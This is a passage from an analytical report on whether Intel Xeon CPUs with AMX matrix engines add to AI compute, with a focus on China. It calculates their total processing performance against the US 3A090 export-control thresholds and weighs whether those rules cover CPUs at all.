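China's stock of AI chips is the more relevant comparison for export controls. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022, including the chips that China makes itself. That is 3.9 million of 39 million H100-equivalents. The world's AMX processors amount to about two-thirds of China's stock, but only some of them are in China. If we assume that China has a fifth of them, those would represent 0.5 million H100-equivalents, or about an eighth of its AI chip stock.

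### Who owns the processors

Published sources don't break down the AMX fleet by country or type of owner, but they do show that hyperscalers, the operators of the largest cloud data centres, spend by far the most on servers. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) cites TrendForce's estimate that nine cloud companies will invest more than $886.7 billion in 2026, with five North American companies accounting for nearly 90 percent. That money also pays for buildings, AI chips and much else besides CPUs, so it indicates who has purchasing power but not who owns the Xeons.

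Kechichian lists cloud services from Oracle, Microsoft, AWS and Google that run on Xeon 6, and the service names confirm that all four rent out AMX processors. The same companies are also replacing Intel CPUs. According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Vera*, hyperscalers have introduced their own Arm CPUs, which has closed off a large part of Intel's market. Organisations that run their own servers, such as banks, governments and universities, have less reason to design a chip, so they probably own a larger share of AMX processors than of new server CPUs in general.

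The biggest holders of Xeons are probably the cloud companies, which already own most of the AI chips. This limits how much the installed CPUs could change the distribution of AI compute. They would add proportionally more to the AI compute of organisations with many servers and few GPUs.

### How much of it is idle

The 2.5 million H100-equivalents are a theoretical total, available only if every owner stopped all other work and every AMX unit ran at its peak rate. A more realistic estimate would count only the capacity the processors have to spare while doing the jobs their owners bought them for.

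An Intel marketing sheet describes 40 percent utilisation as "typical" for servers. If that held for the whole AMX fleet, 60 percent of its capacity, or about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would be idle at any moment. Intel's figure is a passing remark in a power-efficiency comparison, not a survey result, and utilisation differs between, for example, a cloud company and a hospital.

When a program occupies a core, the core's AMX unit is mostly unavailable to other programs, even if it is unused, because the core has to issue each AMX instruction and load each tile from memory. Idle capacity is therefore not much larger just because ordinary programs such as databases and web servers hardly ever use AMX.

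The true spare capacity is smaller than 60 percent, partly because operators keep some in reserve for busy hours and machine failures. A server with idle cores may also have no free memory, and a sizeable model needs a lot of it. AI work on the idle cores competes with other programs for memory bandwidth and the chip's limited power, so it may slow the owner's main workload.

Some processors already serve AI in another way, as hosts that feed data to GPUs. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) forecasts that AI servers will make up 17 percent of all servers shipped in 2026. *Agentic AI重塑AI基礎設施* (2026), from the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, forecasts 9.8 million CPUs for AI servers in 2027, up 84 percent from the year before, which implies about 5.3 million in 2026.

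Most of these hosts probably have no AMX. Nvidia's 12 percent of the market is about 4.9 million processors. Techzine's *AMD gains ground in servers thanks to AI boom* links demand for Nvidia's Grace CPU to racks of Nvidia GPUs. The comparison is rough because TrendForce and DIGITIMES may define the categories differently. Intel still supplies some hosts, including the one for Nvidia's DGX Rubin NVL8 system, according to Kechichian. Hosts probably make up less than a tenth of the AMX fleet, so subtracting them would barely change the total.

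### The 2026 shortage and what a buyer could get

Anyone who wanted CPU compute for AI would have to buy or rent it, and server CPUs were hard to buy in 2026. Jon Peddie Research reports that demand exceeded supply in the third quarter even though sales were 23 percent higher than a year earlier. Intel could not fill its orders because its own factories lacked capacity, and a capacity shortage at TSMC limited AMD, as 蘇 reports.

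Demand from AI caused much of this. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and between calls to its model it searches databases, runs programs and calls other software. CPUs do that work. TrendForce's *AI Inference Era* describes inference clusters moving from one CPU for every eight GPUs towards one for each GPU. AI companies therefore want more CPUs to work alongside their GPUs, which leaves fewer for anyone hoping to use CPUs in place of GPUs.

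Large customers got most of what was available. According to DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：供料限制箝制出貨力道 3Q26全球伺服器將季增2.8％* (2026), purchases of servers by big American cloud companies rose 11.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while shipments by brand-name vendors fell 5.6 percent. The vendors faced tighter supply limits than the cloud companies, and their business customers were less willing to accept price rises. The shortage will probably last through 2027, according to DIGITIMES's CPU forecast.

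Chinese customers responded by signing long-term deals with Intel and AMD for server CPUs, according to press reports summarised in *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (James, 2026). The deals guarantee volumes for about a year, and sometimes for two years or longer, but don't fix prices, which had risen by more than 40 percent. *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) quotes Intel on a growing number of long-term supply agreements in general, so the Chinese deals seem to be part of a wider pattern. Chinese companies can therefore still contract for American server CPUs in bulk, but the deals aren't evidence of an attempt to replace AI chips, because ordinary cloud services and AI agents need the same processors.

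Intel's output limits new purchases. The 10.7 million AMX processors estimated for 2026 amount to about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. To match the peak arithmetic of 100,000 H100s, a buyer would need 1.2 million 32-core Xeons, or 11 percent of that year's AMX output. The buyer would need only 250,000 of the 128-core model, but these are Intel's most expensive processors. Existing customers had ordered more than Intel could make, so an order of either size would be hard to place, and it would also be difficult to keep secret.

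Renting avoids the wait for delivery, but cloud companies can only rent out processors they have managed to buy. Second-hand servers are another possible source. If servers last five or six years, owners will begin to discard the first AMX models in large numbers around 2028 or 2029.

### How much one task could use

A single task can use only the processors that one operator controls or can coordinate. The 30 million AMX chips belong to very many owners, in separate buildings and on separate networks, so no single owner could direct more than a small part of the total.

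Inference is easy to divide among many servers, because each can hold its own copy of a model and answer its own requests. Training one model across them is much harder, because they have to exchange results continually.

Software further reduces the usable compute. In the MLPerf comparison, an 86-core Xeon delivered 25% to 40% of the output expected from its peak arithmetic rate. If the whole AMX fleet ran only inference at that efficiency, its 2.5 million H100-equivalents would match the output of 0.6 to 1 million actual H100s.

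A single operator has much less capacity. A company's 100,000 servers, each with two 32-core AMX chips, would have the peak arithmetic of about 17,000 H100s. If 60 percent of that is idle, the company has about 10,000 H100-equivalents to spare, before reserving any for busy hours. At the software efficiency seen in MLPerf, this spare capacity would do the inference work of 2,500 to 4,000 H100s. That is enough to serve a small or medium-sized model to a great many users, but it is only about 0.01 percent of the world's AI chip capacity.

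## Total processing performance worked out for server CPUs

Total processing performance (TPP) is the main measure in the US rules on AI chips. The strictest controls begin at a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800. A 32-core Xeon running at 2.5 GHz, the average chip in the central estimate of the installed base, scores about 1,300, which is below every threshold. Intel's largest Xeons score roughly 2,000 to 6,700. For several of them, the result depends on which clock speed is used, and the definition of TPP doesn't mention clock speed.

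### How the rules define TPP

American officials have long used theoretical speed to decide which processors need an export licence. In 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as BIS was then called, raised the licence-exception limit for general-purpose microprocessors from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

TPP does the same job for AI chips. It belongs to ECCN 3A090, the entry in the US export control list that covers advanced AI chips. The formula in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's continuously updated online edition, is:

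TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations, as data sheets normally do, so total processing performance is the data sheet's TOPS or TFLOPS figure multiplied by the bit length. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, which comes to 4,800 in both cases.

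BIS uses the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication and ignores the length of the running total. AMX multiplies 8-bit integers but adds the products into 32-bit totals, so counting the totals would make its score four times as high. If a chip supports several number formats with different scores, the highest score applies. For chips that can skip zeros, BIS counts only the speed on dense matrices, so the doubled figure that Nvidia advertises for the H100 doesn't count.

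BIS requires MacTOPS to be the maximum "theoretically possible", which it assumes is the highest value the manufacturer claims in its documentation. Memory bandwidth and software quality don't affect TPP, so a Xeon that reaches a quarter of its peak in practice gets the same score as one that reaches all of it.

The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

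A die is a single piece of silicon, and a processor may contain several. The applicable area, in square millimetres, is the total area of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in all recent server processors. The controls use density to identify small chips that are fast for their size, because a buyer could combine many of them to match one large chip.

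### The thresholds in 3A090

The two measures together place a chip in paragraph 3A090.a, in paragraph 3A090.b or outside both.

| TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Below 1.6 | Neither |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Below 3.2 | Neither |
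| Below 1,600 | Any | Neither |

For data-centre chips, 3A090.b is the lighter category because it makes them eligible for License Exception NAC, which lets a company export some chips after notifying BIS, while chips in 3A090.a need a full licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both paragraphs if they score below 4,800. Intel sells its server Xeons for data centres, so they don't qualify for that exemption, although a workstation version of the same silicon could. The classifications below assume that 3A090 applies to CPUs, which is a separate legal question.

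These thresholds date from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the original parameters with simpler ones and created the NAC exception. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the first version. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), a February correction, contains the full entry with the same numbers.

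The numbers still seem to be current in December 2026. The eCFR text for 12 August 2026 has the same limits for 3A090.b and the same definitions. Two other amendments in 2026 dealt with different matters. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) covered licence applications for exports to China, and in April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended a deadline for chip designers. The latest rule took effect on 19 November. Its changes, set out in the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mostly concern data centres abroad, countries with a high risk of diversion and the checks that chip factories must make, and include no new values for TPP or density.

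The November rule uses TPP in a new way, to measure the computing power of whole data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for covered chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That equals about 760 H100s, or about 2,860 of Intel's 128-core Xeons scored at their base clock. The requirement applies only to chips in 3A090 and related entries, so a data centre with only small Xeons wouldn't trigger it, however many it had.

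### A shortcut for AMX processors

An AMX core performs up to 2,048 INT8 or 1,024 BF16 operations per cycle. Multiplied by the bit length, both come to 16,384. The choice of format therefore makes no difference, and the score depends only on the number of cores and the clock speed:

TPP = 16.4 × cores × clock speed in GHz

An AMX processor reaches a TPP of 1,600 when its number of cores times its clock speed in GHz is about 98. It reaches 2,400 at about 146 and 4,800 at about 293. A 64-core processor therefore reaches 2,400 at 2.29 GHz, and a 128-core processor reaches 4,800 at the same speed.

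AVX-512 vector units run at an eighth of the AMX rate, so a chip that relies on them has a TPP of 2.05 × cores × GHz. Even a 128-core Xeon at 3.9 GHz would score only 1,022 without AMX. Intel could therefore bring any of its Xeons below every threshold by disabling AMX, and CSET expects American designers to do this for the Chinese market if the controls remain.

Dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's 15,824 gives its H100-equivalents by peak arithmetic. The threshold of 4,800 corresponds to 0.30 H100s and the threshold of 1,600 to 0.10.

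Even in the high estimate of the installed base, the average processor has 48 cores at 2.8 GHz and scores only 2,202. A chip with that score is in 3A090.b only if its density is at least 3.2, which requires a die area of 688 square millimetres or less. Intel's large Xeons have much lower densities, so most of the 30 million AMX processors in service probably fall outside both paragraphs on performance alone. Sales by model aren't public, so the share that crosses a threshold is unknown.

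### Worked examples

The 128-core Xeon 6980P is the clearest case of a processor whose category depends on the clock speed. Source Code, a computer reseller, lists a base clock of 2.0 GHz and a maximum turbo of 3.9 GHz. At the base clock, the score is:

16.384 × 128 × 2.0 = 4,194

This puts the chip's total processing performance below 4,800. Intel doesn't give the die area, but the three compute dies and two input/output dies probably total about 2,300 square millimetres. The performance density would then be about 1.8, which is high enough for 3A090.b.

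The score reaches 4,800, the 3A090.a threshold, at 2.29 GHz, only 14 percent above the base clock. Source Code gives no all-core turbo for this model. If it is 3.2 GHz, the figure Lenovo lists for the 86-core Xeon 6787P, the score is 6,711, well above the threshold. One research paper gives a peak of 784 INT8 TOPS for this generation, which corresponds to a TPP of 6,272, also above the threshold.

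The 64-core Xeon 8592+, the largest model of the fifth generation, is on the border of the lower category, 3A090.b. It has a base clock of 1.9 GHz and an all-core turbo of 2.9 GHz, and its two dies measure about 763 square millimetres each, 1,526 in total. At the base clock it scores 1,992 with a density of 1.3. A chip that scores between 1,600 and 2,400 needs a density of at least 3.2 to be in 3A090.b, so this one is in neither paragraph. At the all-core turbo it scores 3,041 with a density of 2.0, which puts it in 3A090.b.

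This chip enters 3A090.b at about 2.33 GHz, when its density reaches 1.6. It reaches a TPP of 2,400 at a slightly lower clock speed, 2.29 GHz, but its density there is only 1.57.

Processors without a matrix engine score much lower, even with more cores. AMD's EPYC 9965 has 192 cores and a base clock of 2.25 GHz, which gives a TPP of 885 from its vector units. At its maximum boost of 3.7 GHz, the score is 1,455, still below the lowest threshold. Amazon's Graviton4 has 96 Arm cores at 2.8 GHz. Each core has four 128-bit vector units, and if every unit can start one matrix-multiply instruction per cycle, the core performs 4 × 32 × 2 = 256 INT8 operations per cycle. This matches the AVX-512 rate and gives a TPP of about 551.

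| Processor | Clock speed | TPP | Performance density | Paragraph, if 3A090 applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon with 32 cores | 2.5 GHz | 1,311 | Not needed | Neither |
| Xeon 8592+, 64 cores | 1.9 GHz (base) | 1,992 | 1.3 | Neither |
| Xeon 8592+, 64 cores | 2.9 GHz (all-core turbo) | 3,041 | 2.0 | 3A090.b |
| Xeon 6787P, 86 cores | 2.0 GHz (base) | 2,818 | Uncertain | 3A090.b if the dies total 1,761 mm² or less |
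| Xeon 6787P, 86 cores | 3.2 GHz (all-core turbo) | 4,509 | Uncertain | Probably 3A090.b |
| Xeon 6952P, 96 cores | 2.1 GHz (base) | 3,303 | About 1.4 | Probably neither |
| Xeon 6980P, 128 cores | 2.0 GHz (base) | 4,194 | About 1.8 | 3A090.b |
| Xeon 6980P, 128 cores | 3.2 GHz (assumed all-core turbo) | 6,711 | About 2.9 | 3A090.a |
| AMD EPYC 9965, 192 cores | 2.25 GHz (base) | 885 | Not needed | Neither |
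| AWS Graviton4, 96 cores | 2.8 GHz | 551 | Not needed | Neither |
| Nvidia H100 | As advertised | 15,824 | 19 | 3A090.a |

The H100 fits nearly ten times as much arithmetic into each square millimetre as the 8592+ does at its all-core turbo. A CPU uses most of its area for caches, general-purpose logic and connections to memory and other devices. To reach a density of 5.92, the 8592+ would need a TPP of about 9,000, so in practice a large Xeon can only fall under 3A090.a by reaching a TPP of 4,800.

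### Which clock speed counts

The choice of clock speed affects the result more than any other ambiguity in the definition. Makers of AI chips usually publish a peak speed in TOPS, so companies don't have to choose a clock speed for those chips. CPU documentation rarely includes a peak figure, as CSET points out, so companies have to calculate it themselves and choose between the base clock and a turbo clock. CSET asked BIS to set a standard for CPUs, but the definition in the eCFR text for August 2026 still doesn't mention clock speed.

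BIS asks for the theoretical maximum, which suggests using a turbo clock rather than the base clock, a speed the chip should be able to sustain under heavy work. CSET uses the advertised all-core turbo clock, or the base clock for models without one. It doesn't count overclocking, which means running the chip faster than its rated speed.

A stricter reading would use the maximum turbo, the highest speed a chip can reach with only a few cores active, which is 3.9 GHz for the 6980P. The formula adds up the TPP of each processing unit. If each core counts as a unit and any one of them can reach 3.9 GHz, the sum is 8,179. The chip can't actually run at that rate, because its cores can't all reach 3.9 GHz together. The all-core turbo is more sensible for a measure of the whole chip, although the definition doesn't rule out the higher figure.

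Using maximum turbo instead of all-core turbo often doesn't change a chip's category. At either speed, the 6980P is in 3A090.a and the 8592+ is in 3A090.b. The 8592+ has a TPP of 4,089 at 3.9 GHz. Using the base clock moves both chips down a category.

Intel's other large Xeon 6 models behave the same way. Source Code lists two 96-core models, the 6952P with a base clock of 2.1 GHz and the 6972P at 2.4 GHz. Both cross 4,800 at 3.05 GHz. The 72-core 6960P scores 3,185 at its base clock of 2.7 GHz and 4,601 at its maximum turbo of 3.9 GHz, so it stays below 4,800 at every clock speed Intel advertises.

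AMX makes the choice harder because its power draw may stop a Xeon from holding its normal all-core turbo. Whether this lowers the TPP depends on why the chip slows down. If it slows down only because it reaches a power or temperature limit, a theoretical maximum should probably ignore that. CSET's calculation assumes proper cooling, data already in the registers and no memory delays. If Intel builds in a lower top speed for AMX code, that speed is the better figure because the chip can never run AMX faster.

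Such a limit would have to be severe to change the results. The 6980P would fall below 4,800 only if AMX ran under 2.29 GHz, 28 percent below its all-core turbo of 3.2 GHz. The 8592+ would fall outside 3A090.b only if AMX ran under 2.33 GHz, 20 percent below its all-core turbo.

Intel could settle much of this by publishing an INT8 or BF16 peak for each model, since BIS assumes that the manufacturer's highest claim is the maximum. This would also give Intel some influence over a chip's category. A published peak of 590 INT8 TOPS would give a chip a total processing performance of 4,720, just under the 4,800 threshold, while 600 would put it in 3A090.a. However, BIS might not accept an understated figure, because it also asks for the maximum theoretically possible.

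### Whether to add the vector units to the matrix engine

BIS defines TPP as a sum over all processing units on the chip, and a Xeon core has both a matrix engine and vector units. The definition doesn't settle whether the core is one processing unit or several. If the core is one unit, the matrix engine alone sets its score, because AMX is the fastest way to use it. If the vector units count separately, the score rises by an eighth:

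TPP = (16.38 + 2.05) × cores × GHz = 18.4 × cores × GHz

There is a technical case for adding vector and matrix throughput together, because one AMX tile multiplication keeps the matrix engine busy for 16 cycles, and in principle the core can start vector instructions during that time. But programs have little reason to do this, since AMX is eight times as fast at the same arithmetic. CSET used the instruction set and number format that gave each chip its highest score, and doesn't appear to have added the two together.

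The extra eighth changes the classification only of chips already close to a threshold. The 86-core 6787P at its all-core turbo would rise from 4,509 to 5,072, which would move it from 3A090.b to 3A090.a. The 6980P at its base clock would rise from 4,194 to 4,719 and remain just below the 4,800 threshold. The 8592+ would rise from 1,992 to 2,241 and remain outside both paragraphs.

### Several dies in one package

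Large Xeons combine several dies in one package. If BIS scored each die separately, a maker could stay below the thresholds by splitting a processor into smaller parts. Each half of the 8592+ has 32 cores and would score 1,520 at the all-core turbo, which is below the lowest threshold.

Explanations from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) indicate that the 3A090 thresholds apply to the finished package. In January 2025, BIS warned that a customer could order dies from one company and have another assemble them into a product above those thresholds. Two processors in separate sockets are separate packages, so their scores are not added together, even when they work in the same server.

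The same concern led BIS to add a check based on transistor counts. A chip factory can't easily tell from a design file how fast the finished chip will be, and customers may misstate its performance. Since early 2025, factories and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise, for example by confirming that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or by getting a statement of the chip's TPP and density from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. The designer of a large CPU would therefore have to choose a clock speed before signing the statement.

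### Which dies count towards density

The applicable die area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, but not memory chips. Many server CPUs put their cores on some dies and their connections to memory and other devices on separate input/output dies. The input/output dies do little or no matrix arithmetic, but if they are logic dies with non-planar transistors, their area lowers the performance density.

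Counting the input/output dies towards the applicable area can change the result for the 96-core Xeon 6952P. Its total processing performance at base clock is 3,303, so it falls in 3A090.b only if its applicable area is 2,064 square millimetres or less. The compute dies alone probably cover about 1,800 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 1.8 and puts the chip in 3A090.b. With the input/output dies, the area is about 2,300 square millimetres and the density is 1.4, so the chip falls in neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b. Both areas are rough estimates, but the wording of the definition supports using the larger one.

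The density test therefore favours large processors with modest TPP scores. A maker could in theory take a chip out of 3A090.b by adding silicon. A processor with a TPP of 3,000, for example, falls outside the paragraph once its applicable area exceeds 1,875 square millimetres, though extra area makes no difference at a TPP of 4,800 or above. Adding silicon just to avoid a licence requirement would be expensive, and Intel's dies are large for ordinary engineering reasons.

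Die area is harder to find than core counts and clock speeds. CSET could not find it for some chips, so it could not calculate their performance density. For a Xeon with a total processing performance between 2,400 and 4,800, a missing die area can leave an outsider unable to tell whether 3A090.b covers the chip.

### CSET's count of CPUs above the thresholds

CSET's analysis is the main attempt to apply these rules to CPUs as a group. Its researchers examined over 900 AI chip products, including CPUs that speed up AI work, and focused on checking those with a TPP of at least 1,600. For each one, they looked at total performance, performance density and whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centres.

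For a few chips, including Nvidia's Grace CPU Superchip, CSET multiplied the designer's own TOPS figure by the bit length. For most CPUs, it had to calculate the peak from the number of cores, the operations per core per cycle and the all-core boost frequency, as in the examples above. This method gives an upper bound, which CSET considers consistent with the rules because BIS also uses theoretical peaks.

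They found 13 Xeons that appeared eligible for the NAC exception, which for data-centre chips means 3A090.b. Tesla's D1 and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy might need a full licence. Tachyum, a start-up, has repeatedly delayed Prodigy, a CPU with a large matrix unit in every core. Tesla designed the D1 to train its own driving software. The D1's advertised BF16 peak of 362 TFLOPS gives it a TPP of 5,792. The 13 Xeons matter more because none of the other four products is a server CPU that companies buy in large numbers.

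The analysis appears to date from 2024. CSET cites Intel's 2023 revenue and describes the fifth-generation Xeon as recent. It also treats as current an older warning sign for chip factories, based on 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS did not introduce the 30-billion-transistor presumption until January 2025.

CSET lists no Xeon in its top group, but it doesn't seem to have updated its counts for Xeon 6. By its method, the 6980P would need a full licence if its all-core turbo is above 2.29 GHz, and so would the two 96-core models if theirs are above 3.05 GHz. An updated count would therefore probably include at least one widely sold server CPU in 3A090.a, and more than 13 Xeons across the two paragraphs.

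The count also depends heavily on CSET's use of the all-core boost clock. The fourth and fifth generations have at most 64 cores. To reach a TPP of 2,400, a 64-core chip needs 2.29 GHz and a 60-core chip needs 2.44 GHz. Intel's models with that many cores have base clocks of about 2 GHz, and their dies are too large to meet the alternative threshold, a TPP of 1,600 with a performance density of 3.2. If BIS told companies to use the base clock, most and perhaps all of the 13 Xeons would drop out of 3A090.b.

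## Whether AI chip rules cover CPUs at all

ECCN 3A090 probably covers a server CPU that is fast enough, but BIS has never publicly confirmed this, and Intel seems to classify at least one Xeon with AMX as an ordinary mass-market product. Even if 3A090 leaves CPUs out, several older or broader US controls apply when the buyer is a military body, a blacklisted company or a supercomputing centre. A civilian company in China that wants mid-range Xeons faces almost no restriction under either reading.

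### The wording of 3A090

The Bureau of Industry and Security's February 2025 text of 3A090 covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" that reach the performance limits. A CPU is an integrated circuit, and its cores are digital processing units in any ordinary sense. The exemption for chips not meant for data centres doesn't apply to Intel's server Xeons, because Intel markets them for data centres.

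On this reading, coverage depends only on whether a CPU meets the numerical thresholds. At their all-core turbo clocks, the 128-core Xeon 6980P falls under 3A090.a and the 64-core 8592+ under 3A090.b, while most Xeons fall under neither. CSET's researchers doubt that BIS meant to control CPUs, but they also conclude that a CPU above the thresholds needs a licence anyway.

The main objection to applying 3A090 to CPUs comes from another note, in which BIS lists the kinds of chip the entry covers. The list includes graphics, tensor and neural processors, accelerators, programmable logic and application-specific chips, but not CPUs. The omission looks deliberate, because BIS did mention CPUs in a weaker entry, 3A991.p, which it updated at the same time.

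According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, 3A991.p originally applied to chips with 8 TOPS or more, or with very fast connections to other chips. Even without AMX, a 32-core Xeon reaches about 20 TOPS on its vector units, so nearly every modern server CPU qualifies. The entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which restrict sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea but not to China. Intel could argue that BIS considered CPUs, put them in this entry, and left them out of the stricter one.

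That argument works only if the list in 3A090 is exhaustive. The word "include" normally introduces examples, and the note ends with a reference to further examples elsewhere in the control list. The list also contains accelerators, and Intel advertises AMX as an accelerator built into the CPU.

One textual sign that the list could be exhaustive is a later note that refers to chips "excluded" from 3A090 under either the data-centre exemption or the list. A list of examples can't exclude anything, so the reference makes sense only if chips missing from the list are outside 3A090. The reference could also be a numbering mistake. BIS inserted a long new note ahead of the others in January 2025, which may have left a cross-reference pointing to the wrong note.

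On balance, the wording favours covering CPUs, but not by much. BIS defined the entry by performance and explicitly exempted chips not meant for data centres. It could easily have exempted CPUs too if it had wanted to.

### What BIS has said

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed a related question when it answered public comments on the original chip rules. One commenter objected to 4A090, the companion entry for computers that contain 3A090 chips, because a single such chip could bring a civilian computer under control. BIS replied that exporters already had to work out the performance of a computer's CPU under an older rule, and that they must apply the same analysis to 4A090. The reply shows that BIS expects exporters to look at the chips inside a computer, but not that a CPU can itself be a 3A090 chip.

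Another commenter asked about parts for routers and switches. BIS answered that it had not intended the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment, and that a router would stay outside 4A090 even if it met the performance thresholds. BIS is therefore willing to consider a product's purpose when it interprets its rules, but it has made no similar statement about CPUs.

When CSET studied the question in about 2024, BIS had not clarified whether its AI chip rules cover CPUs. CSET suggests that BIS may not have expected CPUs to reach the thresholds for some years. BIS has since changed the rules for chip factories, licence applications and overseas data centres, but none of these changes appears to settle the question.

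A company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or a formal classification of a product. The law generally requires BIS to keep such business information confidential, so Intel may already have an answer that is not public.

### How Intel classifies its processors

Intel's product database lists an ECCN for each processor. Intel describes these classifications as recommendations for general information, not legal advice, but they show how it reads the rules.

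Apollo Office Systems, a reseller, lists the 56-core Xeon Max 9480, which has AMX, as 5A992CN3. ECCN 5A992.c covers mass-market products with encryption functions, which Xeons have. The suffix N3 is Intel's code for general-purpose commercial components. Like 3A991.p, 5A992.c carries only anti-terrorism controls, so an ordinary buyer in China doesn't need a licence.

BIS has controlled 5A992 products that reach 3A090's performance levels since October 2022, and a year later it gave them a separate paragraph, 5A992.z. By using the ".c" code instead, Intel implies that the chip limits don't apply to the 9480.

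The reason could be the chip's speed rather than its being a CPU. At its base clock of 1.9 GHz, the 9480 has a TPP of 1,743, and its dies are too large for 3A090.b to cover it at that score. Its TPP reaches 2,400 only at about 2.62 GHz. Intel also launched the chip in early 2023, before the current thresholds existed, so the reseller's code may predate them.

The 6980P would be a better test because it probably meets the 3A090.b limits even at its base clock. If Intel classified it under the ordinary 5A992.c code, that would be strong evidence that the company considers CPUs exempt. Intel's codes for the 6980P and the 8592+ are unconfirmed.

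Intel's published data for exporters is another clue. Intel maintains tables of 64-bit speed and Adjusted Peak Performance, an older export measure, for all its processor families, and it revised the Xeon table in September 2026, but its web page for these tables doesn't mention TPP. Customers who re-export servers would need the TPP figure if 3A090 applied, so the omission suggests that Intel doesn't expect them to check it. This is weak evidence, because Intel could calculate TPP privately and contact only the customers affected.

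### Sales in China

Intel sells server CPUs openly in China. The country accounted for 27 percent of Intel's revenue from all products in 2023, according to CSET. Chinese customers signed long-term supply deals in 2026, and Alibaba Cloud has advertised fifth-generation Xeons as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for running AI models. That generation includes the 8592+, but the advertising doesn't prove that Alibaba uses that chip.

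Intel's open sales of the 8592+ in China don't prove that CPUs are exempt. A data-centre chip in 3A090.b qualifies for License Exception NAC, under which the exporter notifies BIS at least 25 days before shipping and can go ahead if BIS doesn't object. These notices aren't public. Intel could be selling the chip because it considers CPUs exempt, because it uses the base clock in its calculation, or because it has sent BIS a notice.

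Sales of the 6980P would be better evidence, because a data-centre chip in 3A090.a can't use licence exception NAC. If Intel sold it freely to ordinary Chinese customers, it would have to believe either that CPUs are exempt or that the base clock is the right one to use. BIS does not seem to have publicly penalised anyone for exporting a CPU in breach of 3A090.

### Chips that are only partly CPUs

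The disputed list makes no difference for most chips that combine CPU cores with other processors or are hard to classify as CPUs.

| Chip | TPP | If 3A090 covers CPUs | If 3A090 leaves CPUs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Grace, 72 cores at 3.1 GHz | About 460 | Neither paragraph | Neither paragraph |
| Xeon 8592+ at 2.9 GHz | 3,041 | 3A090.b | Neither paragraph |
| Xeon 6980P at 3.2 GHz (assumed) | 6,711 | 3A090.a | Neither paragraph |
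| Tesla D1 | 5,792 | 3A090.a | Probably still 3A090.a |
| AMD MI300A | About 15,700 | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

Nvidia's Grace is clearly a CPU, but it is too slow for it to matter whether the rules cover CPUs. But Nvidia often sells Grace on a module with one or more of its own GPUs, and the GPU can bring the whole module under 4A090. BIS explained in 2023 that adding a 3A090 chip changes the classification of the computer or circuit board that contains it.

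AMD's MI300A has 24 CPU cores and a large GPU in one package. The CPU cores contribute fewer than 200 points to its TPP, and the GPU contributes nearly all the rest. 3A090 applies to chips with "one or more" of the processing units it lists, which include GPUs, so AMD couldn't avoid the rule by calling the package a CPU.

Tesla built the D1 to train AI models, and it fits the listed categories of accelerators and application-specific chips, although CSET analysed it as a CPU. The dispute is therefore about general-purpose server CPUs with matrix engines, and at present mostly about Intel's largest Xeons.

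### Adjusted Peak Performance

The United States controlled fast computers long before it controlled AI chips. The older measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W × peak 64-bit operations per second, in trillions

The result is in weighted teraflops. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Xeons have vector units but get the lower weight, because the definition of a vector processor requires registers that hold at least 64 numbers each, and an AVX-512 register holds eight 64-bit numbers.

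A Xeon core with two AVX-512 units performs 32 floating-point operations per cycle at 64-bit precision. At its base clock of 2.0 GHz, the 128-core Xeon 6980P reaches 128 × 32 × 2.0 billion = 8.2 trillion operations per second. With a weight of 0.3, that is about 2.5 weighted teraflops, and a server with two of these chips reaches 4.9. The limit for computers was 29 weighted teraflops when commenters wrote to BIS about the 2022 rules, and it was due to rise to 70.

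Disabling AMX would cut a Xeon's TPP by seven-eighths but leave its APP unchanged, because AMX has no 64-bit format. The older control, which is based on APP, was designed to cover CPUs but does not count the feature that makes them useful for AI.

### How many Xeons make a supercomputer

The October 2022 rules also introduced a control on supercomputers, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It originally covered machines in or destined for China, and BIS later extended it to Macau and all countries under a US arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence for a chip in the electronics, computer or telecommunications categories of the control list, including 5A992, if it knows the chip will go into such a machine. The requirement therefore applies to Xeons whether or not 3A090 covers them.

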